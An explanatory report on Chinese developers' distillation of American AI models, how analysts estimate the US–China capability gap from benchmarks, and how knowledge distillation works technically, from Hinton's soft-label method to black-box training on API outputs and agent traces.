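# Access to American AI models, distillation by Chinese developers, and the United States' lead in AI

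## The question, the developers and how a model is trained

In artificial intelligence (AI), distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends questions or tasks to a capable model (the teacher), keeps the answers, and trains a second model (the student) to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, mostly to make small, cheap versions of large ones. Chinese developers also do it with the models of American companies, whose terms restrict the use of outputs to build competitors, and by 2026 both the companies and the US government were trying to stop them. How much these efforts can achieve depends on how much of the gap between American and Chinese AI is due to access to American models, and how much to computing power, research skill and other causes.

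In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies use too, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. By November a US official had said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations had called it one factor among several, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report.

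If the American lead rests on who can use American models, then closing accounts and hiding outputs protects it. If it rests mainly on computing power (compute), then chips deserve most of the attention and leaked outputs matter less. Anthropic, the American company that has complained most specifically about distillation, attributes China's closeness to both distillation and access to American chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. When Chhabra (2025) testified for the company in the Senate, however, he ranked access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant controllable factor. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much compute, and that a research lead of a few months matters less.

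### Three claims that are easy to run together

Much of the argument mixes three claims that each need their own evidence: that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, that this training explains much of their progress, and that stopping it would slow them.

The training almost certainly happens. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, found strong evidence for it, and Chinese researchers have described doing it in their own papers. Even the Commerce Ministry's reply largely defended the practice.

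This does not mean that the training accounts for much. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the senators in the same testimony that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. Anthropic reported some 150,000 exchanges between its Claude models and DeepSeek, one of the six companies. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models himself and knows roughly how much data such work takes, judged in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that so few exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model.

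In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. That inference is too quick, because scale is good evidence of effort but does not show how much the outputs contributed. Measuring their contribution would require knowing how good the same model would have been without them, and only the developers are well placed to make that comparison. Benchmark scores alone cannot separate home-grown progress from borrowed progress, as SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours action against distillation, concedes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). Chan (2026) argues in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that the gap between the Chinese model Kimi K3 and the best American models is too narrow for distillation alone to be a good explanation.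 That is plausible, but the gap would also be narrow if distillation worked very well.

Even if American outputs explain much of the progress so far, a cutoff might do little, because developers keep the answers they have already collected and can look for substitutes. Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, rejects both the claim that Chinese progress depends on distillation and the claim that a cutoff would slow it much in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects no more than a temporary setback for some companies, but it reports that China has no developed industry selling such data and that one research team that tried local vendors found the quality poor. The setback could therefore last quite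 a while.

A cutoff could also hurt a company that made most of its progress through its own work, because it could run short of one ingredient at the wrong moment. Something like this may have happened at Z.ai, another of the six, whose next flagship model is late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation.

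### American models as teachers and as tools

"Access to American models" also has two meanings. A developer can use a model as a teacher, training another model on its outputs. Engineers building another model can also use it as a tool to write code, find bugs and analyse experiments, which doesn't require keeping its outputs for training. A company may want both. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax both drew training material from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it for internal software work.

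The benefits of distillation can last longer than those of using a model as a tool. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can store a good answer to an expensive query and train on it again. A tool helps only while the account stays open, although a programmer who loses one coding tool can switch to another, possibly worse one the next morning.

American tools seem to be widely used in China, although the evidence is informal. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) reports that the writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers around Hangzhou and Shanghai in January 2026 and found none using a Chinese coding tool. Wang allowed for some confirmation bias. Anthropic does not sell to companies under Chinese control, but some gain access through cloud services, subsidiaries in Singapore or software that disguises their location, according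 to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*.

Measures against distillation can also affect the ordinary use of American models in China. In spring 2026 Anthropic put hidden code into Claude Code to identify Chinese users, and later described it as an experiment against account abuse and distillation. When users discovered the code, Alibaba ordered its employees to remove Claude software from their computers. Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, doubts that Chinese companies will stop using Claude altogether, since some other large Chinese firms did not copy the ban.

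American developers also use their own models as tools, including some they have not released. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judged that the resulting gains in research speed were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. But by September, Anthropic's chief executive had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, an American company could pull ahead by using a model that Chinese developers cannot query, either to distill it or to use it as a tool.

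### The developers

The main American companies are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. All three have reported attempts by Chinese firms to distill their models.

The six Chinese companies in the advisory have different kinds of businesses. Alibaba, a large e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models and also has projects in robotics and cars. The other five are younger and have a narrower focus. DeepSeek, backed by the investment firm High-Flyer, became famous for its R1 model in early 2025. It does little selling, and *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found one sales job among its 47 openings. Moonshot makes the Kimi models and, judging by its recruitment, puts more effort into marketing than into selling to businesses. MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue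 from consumer products such as a companion app and a video generator, and made 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models and earns most of its money by running them on customers' own machines. Its target clients include state-owned enterprises and government bodies. StepFun makes the Step models.

How much a developer needs American outputs may depend on whether it belongs to a large technology group. Interconnected argues that independent companies distill because they lack good data, whereas Alibaba or ByteDance can draw on their other businesses. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but it relied on the fact that Anthropic's accusations in February 2026 named only independents. Developers with other data are evidently still tempted to distill, since in June Anthropic attributed more than 28 million exchanges to operators affiliated with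 Alibaba, more than to any other Chinese firm in the figures SCSP collected.

### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces. Training adjusts these numbers in stages, and the stages use different resources.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Repeated over enough text, this produces a model with broad knowledge of language, facts and code, but the model does not yet answer questions reliably. Pretraining needs an enormous quantity of text and a great deal of compute. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that a Korean model was pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens,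 and that roughly 70% of the collection came from data that the chipmaker Nvidia had published for anyone to use.

Supervised fine-tuning uses much the same calculation, but the model now learns to reproduce chosen example answers, such as a worked solution to a mathematical problem or the steps that completed a programming task. This stage uses far less text than pretraining. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* puts a typical collection at around a million prompts with high-quality answers. The set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, came to 20 billion tokens, about one six-hundredth of Motif 3's pretraining text. Some developers use much more. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) was trained on 330 billion tokens at this stage.

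Fine-tuning mainly requires good examples, which a developer can get by paying experts, using its own earlier models, or prompting someone else's model. Fine-tuning is the main stage at which Chinese developers use outputs from American models. Some developers also use such material slightly earlier, in a phase they call mid-training, but Lambert thinks it unhelpful to treat the two phases as separate.

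Reinforcement learning works without example answers. The model might make sixteen attempts at a problem, and a checking program marks which ones reached the right result or passed the software tests. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all sixteen fail, the model has nothing to learn from, so it must already be able to solve such problems sometimes. Fine-tuning often gives it that ability.

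This stage requires a large supply of varied tasks, graders that the model cannot fool, and compute. Most of the compute goes into generating attempts at the tasks. As Lambert points out, these attempts have to come from the model being trained, though another company's model can help grade them.

The order of the stages can vary. For *K2-Horizon*, the developers ran reinforcement learning first, tested the models, and then fine-tuned them to fix the weaknesses they found. Developers also try many ideas before finishing a model, so the final training runs do not use most of the compute. Epoch AI found that even MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far less compute than their American rivals, use much more of it on experiments than on final runs.

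### Closed and open-weight models

After training, the developer has a file of parameters and must decide who gets it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the files of their best models to themselves. Customers use these closed models through a subscription or an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer sees the requests and can refuse them, slow them down or close the account.

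An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them, and can train it further. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Japan's llm-jp. Companies' release policies can change, and Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was showing signs of moving towards closed releases.

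Downloading a model gives a developer much more than querying one does. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the makers of the American coding tool Cursor took Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on a large body of code, and then applied reinforcement learning. They started with everything Moonshot's training had put into the parameters. A Chinese company that queries Claude gets only text, and still needs its own pretrained model to train on that text. For this reason, Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model through distillation. That would require the parameter file, which for a leading model is probably several terabytes.

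## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

Estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese models from about six weeks to about ten months behind the best American ones. Much of that range comes from differences in method. To measure the lag, an analyst chooses tests, combines each model's results into a single score, and finds when an American model reached the Chinese model's current score. Each step can change the estimate by months.

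### From many tests to one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Averaging a model's scores across benchmarks is easy but works badly for comparing models over several years. Few models are tested on every benchmark, and once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, their scores differ little even if the models differ a lot on harder tasks.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, gets around this with item response theory, a method from exam design. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

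p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. A program finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. CAISI reports the capabilities on a scale like chess players' Elo ratings, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

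The research group Epoch AI does something similar with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but fits the scores of whole benchmarks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that each benchmark gets a difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model can be rated even if it has been tested on only some of the benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale and GPT-5.5 about 158.

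Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, instead chooses the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. By scaling01's count, tests of agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of the total. The index is therefore a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability, and the choice of weights matters a good deal for Chinese models.

### From a score to a number of months

Raschka (2026) gives a recent example in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which allows comparisons over several years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that level, on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days.

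By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days. K3.1 Pro's score hadn't changed, but another 29 days had passed without an open-weight model beating it. This kind of lag grows by one day every day and drops when a better model comes out. Figures taken at release are therefore near the lowest point, and an average over every day of the year is higher.

The best closed model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The 93-day lag is backward-looking, like almost all published lags. It does not predict how long Chinese developers will need to gain the remaining 31 points, which analysts call the forward-looking gap.

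Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. This comes close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind, at 177 days.

Small differences in the rules also matter:

- **The release date.** Raschka counts to the day the weights come out, and puts Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 95 days behind. If Moonshot published those weights on July 27, as it had promised, the count goes back to April 23, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Customers could already use K3 on July 16, which would make the lag 84 days.
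- **Ties.** Raschka's clock starts when an American model first reaches the score. Epoch AI's starts when the American frontier moves past it. If a Chinese model exactly matched the best American one, Epoch AI would report no lag, while Raschka would report however many days the American model had been out.
- **Trend lines.** An analyst can also draw a line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This removes some of the luck of release dates, but it can hide a sudden jump.

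### The main estimates

The longest series of data on the gap comes from Epoch AI. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of its index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month gap dates from the period before any Chinese model passed GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

These lags are sensitive to small changes in score. When Epoch AI made this estimate, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about two points below OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025. In Epoch AI's later table, after more test results came in, the difference was 0.8 points. Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal, so V3.2 would now count as level with o3. Its lag would then be measured from the release of the first American model more than one point ahead of it, which came no later than GPT-5 in August 2025. A correction of little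 more than a point could therefore shorten the lag by almost four months.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, in the first five months of 2026. It recalculated the index on many random resamplings of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. That rule is generous, and the gap would be six months if the open-weight model's central score had to be higher. Epoch had earlier found an average gap of three months for 2023 to October 2025, so its estimates don't show open-weight models catching up.

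CAISI reported a much longer lag that spring. On May 1, 2026, it put V4 Pro about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. It had run nine benchmarks in cyberattack, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The lag was far from even across them:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
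| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on contest mathematics and nearly matched it on science questions. Most of the eight-month gap comes from the benchmarks in the lower half of the table. CAISI partly estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, but V4 Pro was also weak on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

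The next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was less far behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released on June 16, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyberattack capability, it matched Opus 4.6, from February.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, and within days several commentators declared the American lead over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* relied mainly on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. K3 ranked first there in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on general text. According to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise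 Institute wrote that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

Moonshot itself was more modest, saying in its announcement that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyberattacks or work with long documents.

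In *On Kimi K3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind American ones, with a median guess of six months. He thought the later stages of its training were closer to the American standard than its pretraining was. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz cites, estimated that the pretraining was about eight months behind.

Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. In this table, "neighbouring models" means the American models that scored just below and just above K3, whose release dates give a range for the lag.

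| Estimate for Kimi K3 | Lag |
|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index, counted to the release of the weights | 95 days |
| scaling01, ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Mowshowitz, overall judgement | at least 4 months, probably 6 |

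The ECI figures rest on a preliminary score of 155.5, which scaling01 calculated from early results and which has a likely range of 154 to 158. They are still a better guide to general ability than the Artificial Analysis index, because that index weights most heavily the kind of work K3 does best. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. China had arguably caught up in front-end coding, but not in AI as a whole.

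News reports also gave the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at a record low of 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%. These figures are hard to interpret because percentage gaps shrink on any test where the leading models already score near the maximum. For example, V4 Pro was only six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond when CAISI judged it eight months behind.

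### Kimi K3's cyber scores and the distillation explanation

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, reported that K3's predecessors were four to seven months behind in cyberattack. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.

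K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4%, and the leading American models 76.2% on average. K3 never reached the highest level, where the attacker can run any code, while the American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

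The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did so much worse on the two institutes' cyber tests than on general benchmarks. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of such help. The institutes tested the American models with the filters off, so they would have measured skills that a distiller could hardly have obtained from those answers.

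The mechanism is plausible, but several results count against it as the main explanation:

- K3 also trailed on FrontierMath, and no misuse filter stops a model from solving mathematics problems.
- On GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, Fable 5 refused most of the requests. K3 should have a hole there too, yet it beat both Opus and GPT-5.5, according to Mowshowitz.
- The same profile appeared before Fable 5 existed. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93% on a set of contest mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%.
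- Finding and exploiting flaws mostly requires reasoning about code. A security tester whom Mowshowitz quotes pointed out that Anthropic had not specifically trained its Mythos model for cyberattack, and that the skill came with its general ability in code and mathematics. If K3 had absorbed Claude's full ability in programming, much of the cyber skill should have come along.

The gap is also large partly because American models had recently improved sharply. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported ExploitBench scores of 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. The two sets of results may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored three points lower in the earlier set. But they suggest that K3 was not far below two American models that were between seven weeks and three months old, and well below the newest.

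A simpler explanation is that K3 is weaker in general at very hard reasoning, which advanced exploits and difficult mathematics both require. The biology result does not fit this explanation neatly either. Gaps in the training data may have lowered K3's cyber scores, but those scores are poor evidence of where its other abilities came from.

### What biases the figures

Public benchmarks probably make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a study written between April and July 2026 by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot download. It measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each of a series of scores. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. From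 mid-2024 onwards, counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference.

Estimates of how far behind a single model is can vary widely with the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI, which committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, estimated that the model was eight months behind.

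Tuning to benchmarks is the usual explanation. The crudest form is training on the test questions themselves. Mowshowitz thinks this has become less common, but a developer can still train a model on many similar tasks and neglect abilities that few benchmarks measure. GLM-5.2 may be an example. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private benchmark PortBench. American developers also tune their models to benchmarks, so estimates of the lag are biased only if Chinese developers do it more, which Epoch AI considers plausible.

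Even so, the estimate of eight to ten months may be too high. Evaluators often run private tests through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a faulty installation can lower an open-weight model's score. OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which could inflate American scores. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks were also private, so part of the difference may come from the subject of the tests. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

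Benchmark scores don't usually reflect how many tokens a model uses to get an answer. Moonshot ran all of K3's published tests at maximum effort, which Mowshowitz reports typically takes many more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol use on similar tests. On one set of word puzzles, K3 cost more to run than Fable 5. K3 would probably have looked worse in a comparison at equal cost.

This does not hold for every Chinese model. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. CAISI gives every model the same token budget on its agent tests, which limits the problem in its estimates.

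Most of these figures leave out American models that only their developers' staff can use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and even then the company did not release it generally. Raschka counts only publicly available models, and Epoch AI can rate a model only if it has enough public test results. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but they seem to hold them back for less time. scaling01 thinks the more thorough safety testing at American companies could add about a month to the real gap.

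### Whether the gap is closing

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is narrowing. UK AISI's cyber figures suggest that it is, as do CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 compared with those for V4 Pro, though that comparison covers only two models. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each era begins when an American company releases a new kind of model, which others then work out how to copy. In each era, open-weight models have taken half as long to match the first closed model as they did in the era before. That is good evidence that imitation is getting faster, but American companies keep improving their models in the meantime.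 Developers can therefore match the first reasoning model in record time and still be as far behind the latest one as they were before.

A month of lag represents a larger gap in capability when the leader is improving faster. scaling01 estimated in July that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, or 18 if Mythos Preview is excluded, and that Moonshot was gaining about 14. At the 25-point rate, Moonshot would need about seven months to gain as many points as Anthropic gains in four. scaling01 used the national trend lines to predict that a Chinese model would reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, and in late December 2026 at the earliest.

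Kimi K3.1 Pro may have reached Mythos Preview's level sooner than forecast. By early November it had reached 337 on Raschka's measure, which no closed model before Fable 5.1 had done. That put it ahead of Fable 5, which scaling01 had rated only about one ECI point below Mythos Preview. But this comparison uses two different scales, and K3 had looked closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's indexes than on Epoch's. An ECI score for K3.1 Pro would be a fairer test of the forecast.

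## How one model is trained on another's outputs

How much a developer can extract from a rival's model depends partly on what the rival's interface returns. The original form of distillation requires the probability that the teacher model assigns to every possible next word. An API customer usually gets only the text the teacher generates, and most distillation of closed models uses that text.

### The original method

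Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name. They wanted to turn large networks, which were slow and expensive to run, into small ones that could serve many users. A network normally learns only which answer is right, but a trained network also assigns a probability to each wrong answer, and a small network can learn from those probabilities too. In their example, an image recogniser will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

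The network computes a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. It is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly, so that unlikely answers count for more in training. Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "She poured the tea into the", and only three words are possible:

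| Next word | Teacher's raw score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 50% |
| mug | 2 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 20% |
| shoe | −2 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 30% |

The student learns by reducing the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly its own probabilities q fit the teacher's probabilities p at the same temperature:

L_soft = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

The loss for the numbers in the table is 0.95, and it would fall to 0.71 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Each training step changes the student's raw scores in proportion to the differences between the teacher's probabilities and its own, so the scores for "cup" and "mug" go up and the score for "shoe" goes down.

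If the developer also knows the correct answers, the student can learn from both:

L = (1 − α) T² L_soft + α L_hard

L_hard is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, calculated at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small α. The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on pictures of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A small network made 146 after normal training, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another run, the researchers removed every picture of a 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected its overall bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the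 small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

### What an API returns

For a language model, this calculation must be repeated at every position in a text, over a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 tokens. The teacher's developer can read all of those probabilities, and if the teacher is an open-weight model, so can anyone who downloads it. Google could use the original method when it distills its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones, a practice Toner described to the senators.

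Customers of closed models see much less. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returned probabilities for up to the five most likely tokens at each position, and OpenAI has since raised the limit to 20. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that works with software written for OpenAI's API but ignores requests for token probabilities and returns none.

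Even a complete list of probabilities would be hard to use if the two models divide text differently. One might treat "teacup" as a single token and the other as "tea" and "cup", so their probabilities would refer to different pieces of text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions both this obstacle and the missing probabilities.

Lambert writes in Interconnects that the original method is not possible through an API. This describes normal practice, but it is slightly too strong for an API that returns 20 probabilities, since those often cover most of the total probability.

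### Collecting answers and training on them

Researchers call the text-only version black-box distillation. The developer first chooses prompts, which might be questions from real users for a general assistant, or bug reports from public software projects for a model meant to be better at programming. The student learns little from prompts it already answers well, and prompts that the teacher answers incorrectly produce bad examples.

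The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers. Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research took 200,000 prompts from a cleaned set of real chatbot conversations and had OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat answer each one. Each answer could be at most 1,536 tokens long, so the answers totaled at most 307 million tokens, less than a sixtieth of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3.

Next, the developer throws out bad answers. A program can check a math answer against the known solution or run code against tests. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) kept only records that ended in the correct answer. A person or another model has to judge open-ended answers. Filtering can make the collection better than the teacher's average work. If a teacher has a 40% chance of solving each problem in a set, four attempts at each will produce at least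 one correct solution for about 87% of them, and the student trains only on the correct solutions.

Finally, the student trains on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers by supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y of n tokens, the loss is

L = −Σ_{t=1…n} log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Each term penalises the student for giving a low probability to the token that the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the answer up to that point. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a more elaborate method, calls this one the dominant approach. *EasyDistill* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit from Alibaba Cloud that handles both data generation and fine-tuning, so developers don't have to build the process from scratch.

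Unlike the original method, this one does not give the student the probabilities the teacher assigned to words it did not choose. In the tea example, the API returns only "cup". Fine-tuning then raises the student's score for "cup" and lowers its scores for "mug" and "shoe", although "mug" was a reasonable answer whose score the original method would have raised. The developer could gradually recover the probabilities by repeating the query, since in 1,000 answers the teacher would write "cup" about 879 times, "mug" 119 times and "shoe" twice. But that takes 1,000 queries for one word, and a long answer has thousands of positions, each of which depends on the words before it.

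*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) relates the two methods. Averaged over all the answers a teacher might give, the fine-tuning loss equals the original loss (at a temperature of 1) applied to whole texts. Training on stored answers therefore has the same goal, but gives the student less information about the teacher's probabilities.

The missing information may matter less than expected. In Kim and Rush's translation experiments, the single translation chosen by the teacher accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability from German to English, and 2.3% from Thai to English. Yet students trained on single translations outperformed students trained on word-by-word probabilities in one of the two tests and did about equally well in the other. A small model may be unable to reproduce all of a large model's variety, in which case one good answer is an easier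 target.

A student model can also copy more of its teacher's wording and still give worse answers. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on GPT-5-Chat's answers and compared it with a student trained by their own method. The fine-tuned model shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat, but its answers scored lower.

### What different outputs transfer

A final answer can teach facts, format and style, but often little about method. Problems in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, have whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so each answer carries at most about ten bits of information. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens gives the student something to predict at every step, including where the teacher checked its work or abandoned a bad approach. That makes traces especially valuable for distillation, which is probably one reason American companies now mostly hide or summarise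 them.

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, produce a different kind of record. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this record as the agent's actions, the observations that follow and the resulting changes to its surroundings. In the survey's example, a programming agent must update software to work with a new version of a library. It traces a failed test to a function that the library has dropped, replaces the function everywhere, and finds that this breaks something else. It then undoes the change, adds a small wrapper that works with the new version, and runs all the tests again. A student trained on this record could learn to run the full tests and undo a bad fix, which it could not see from the finished code alone.

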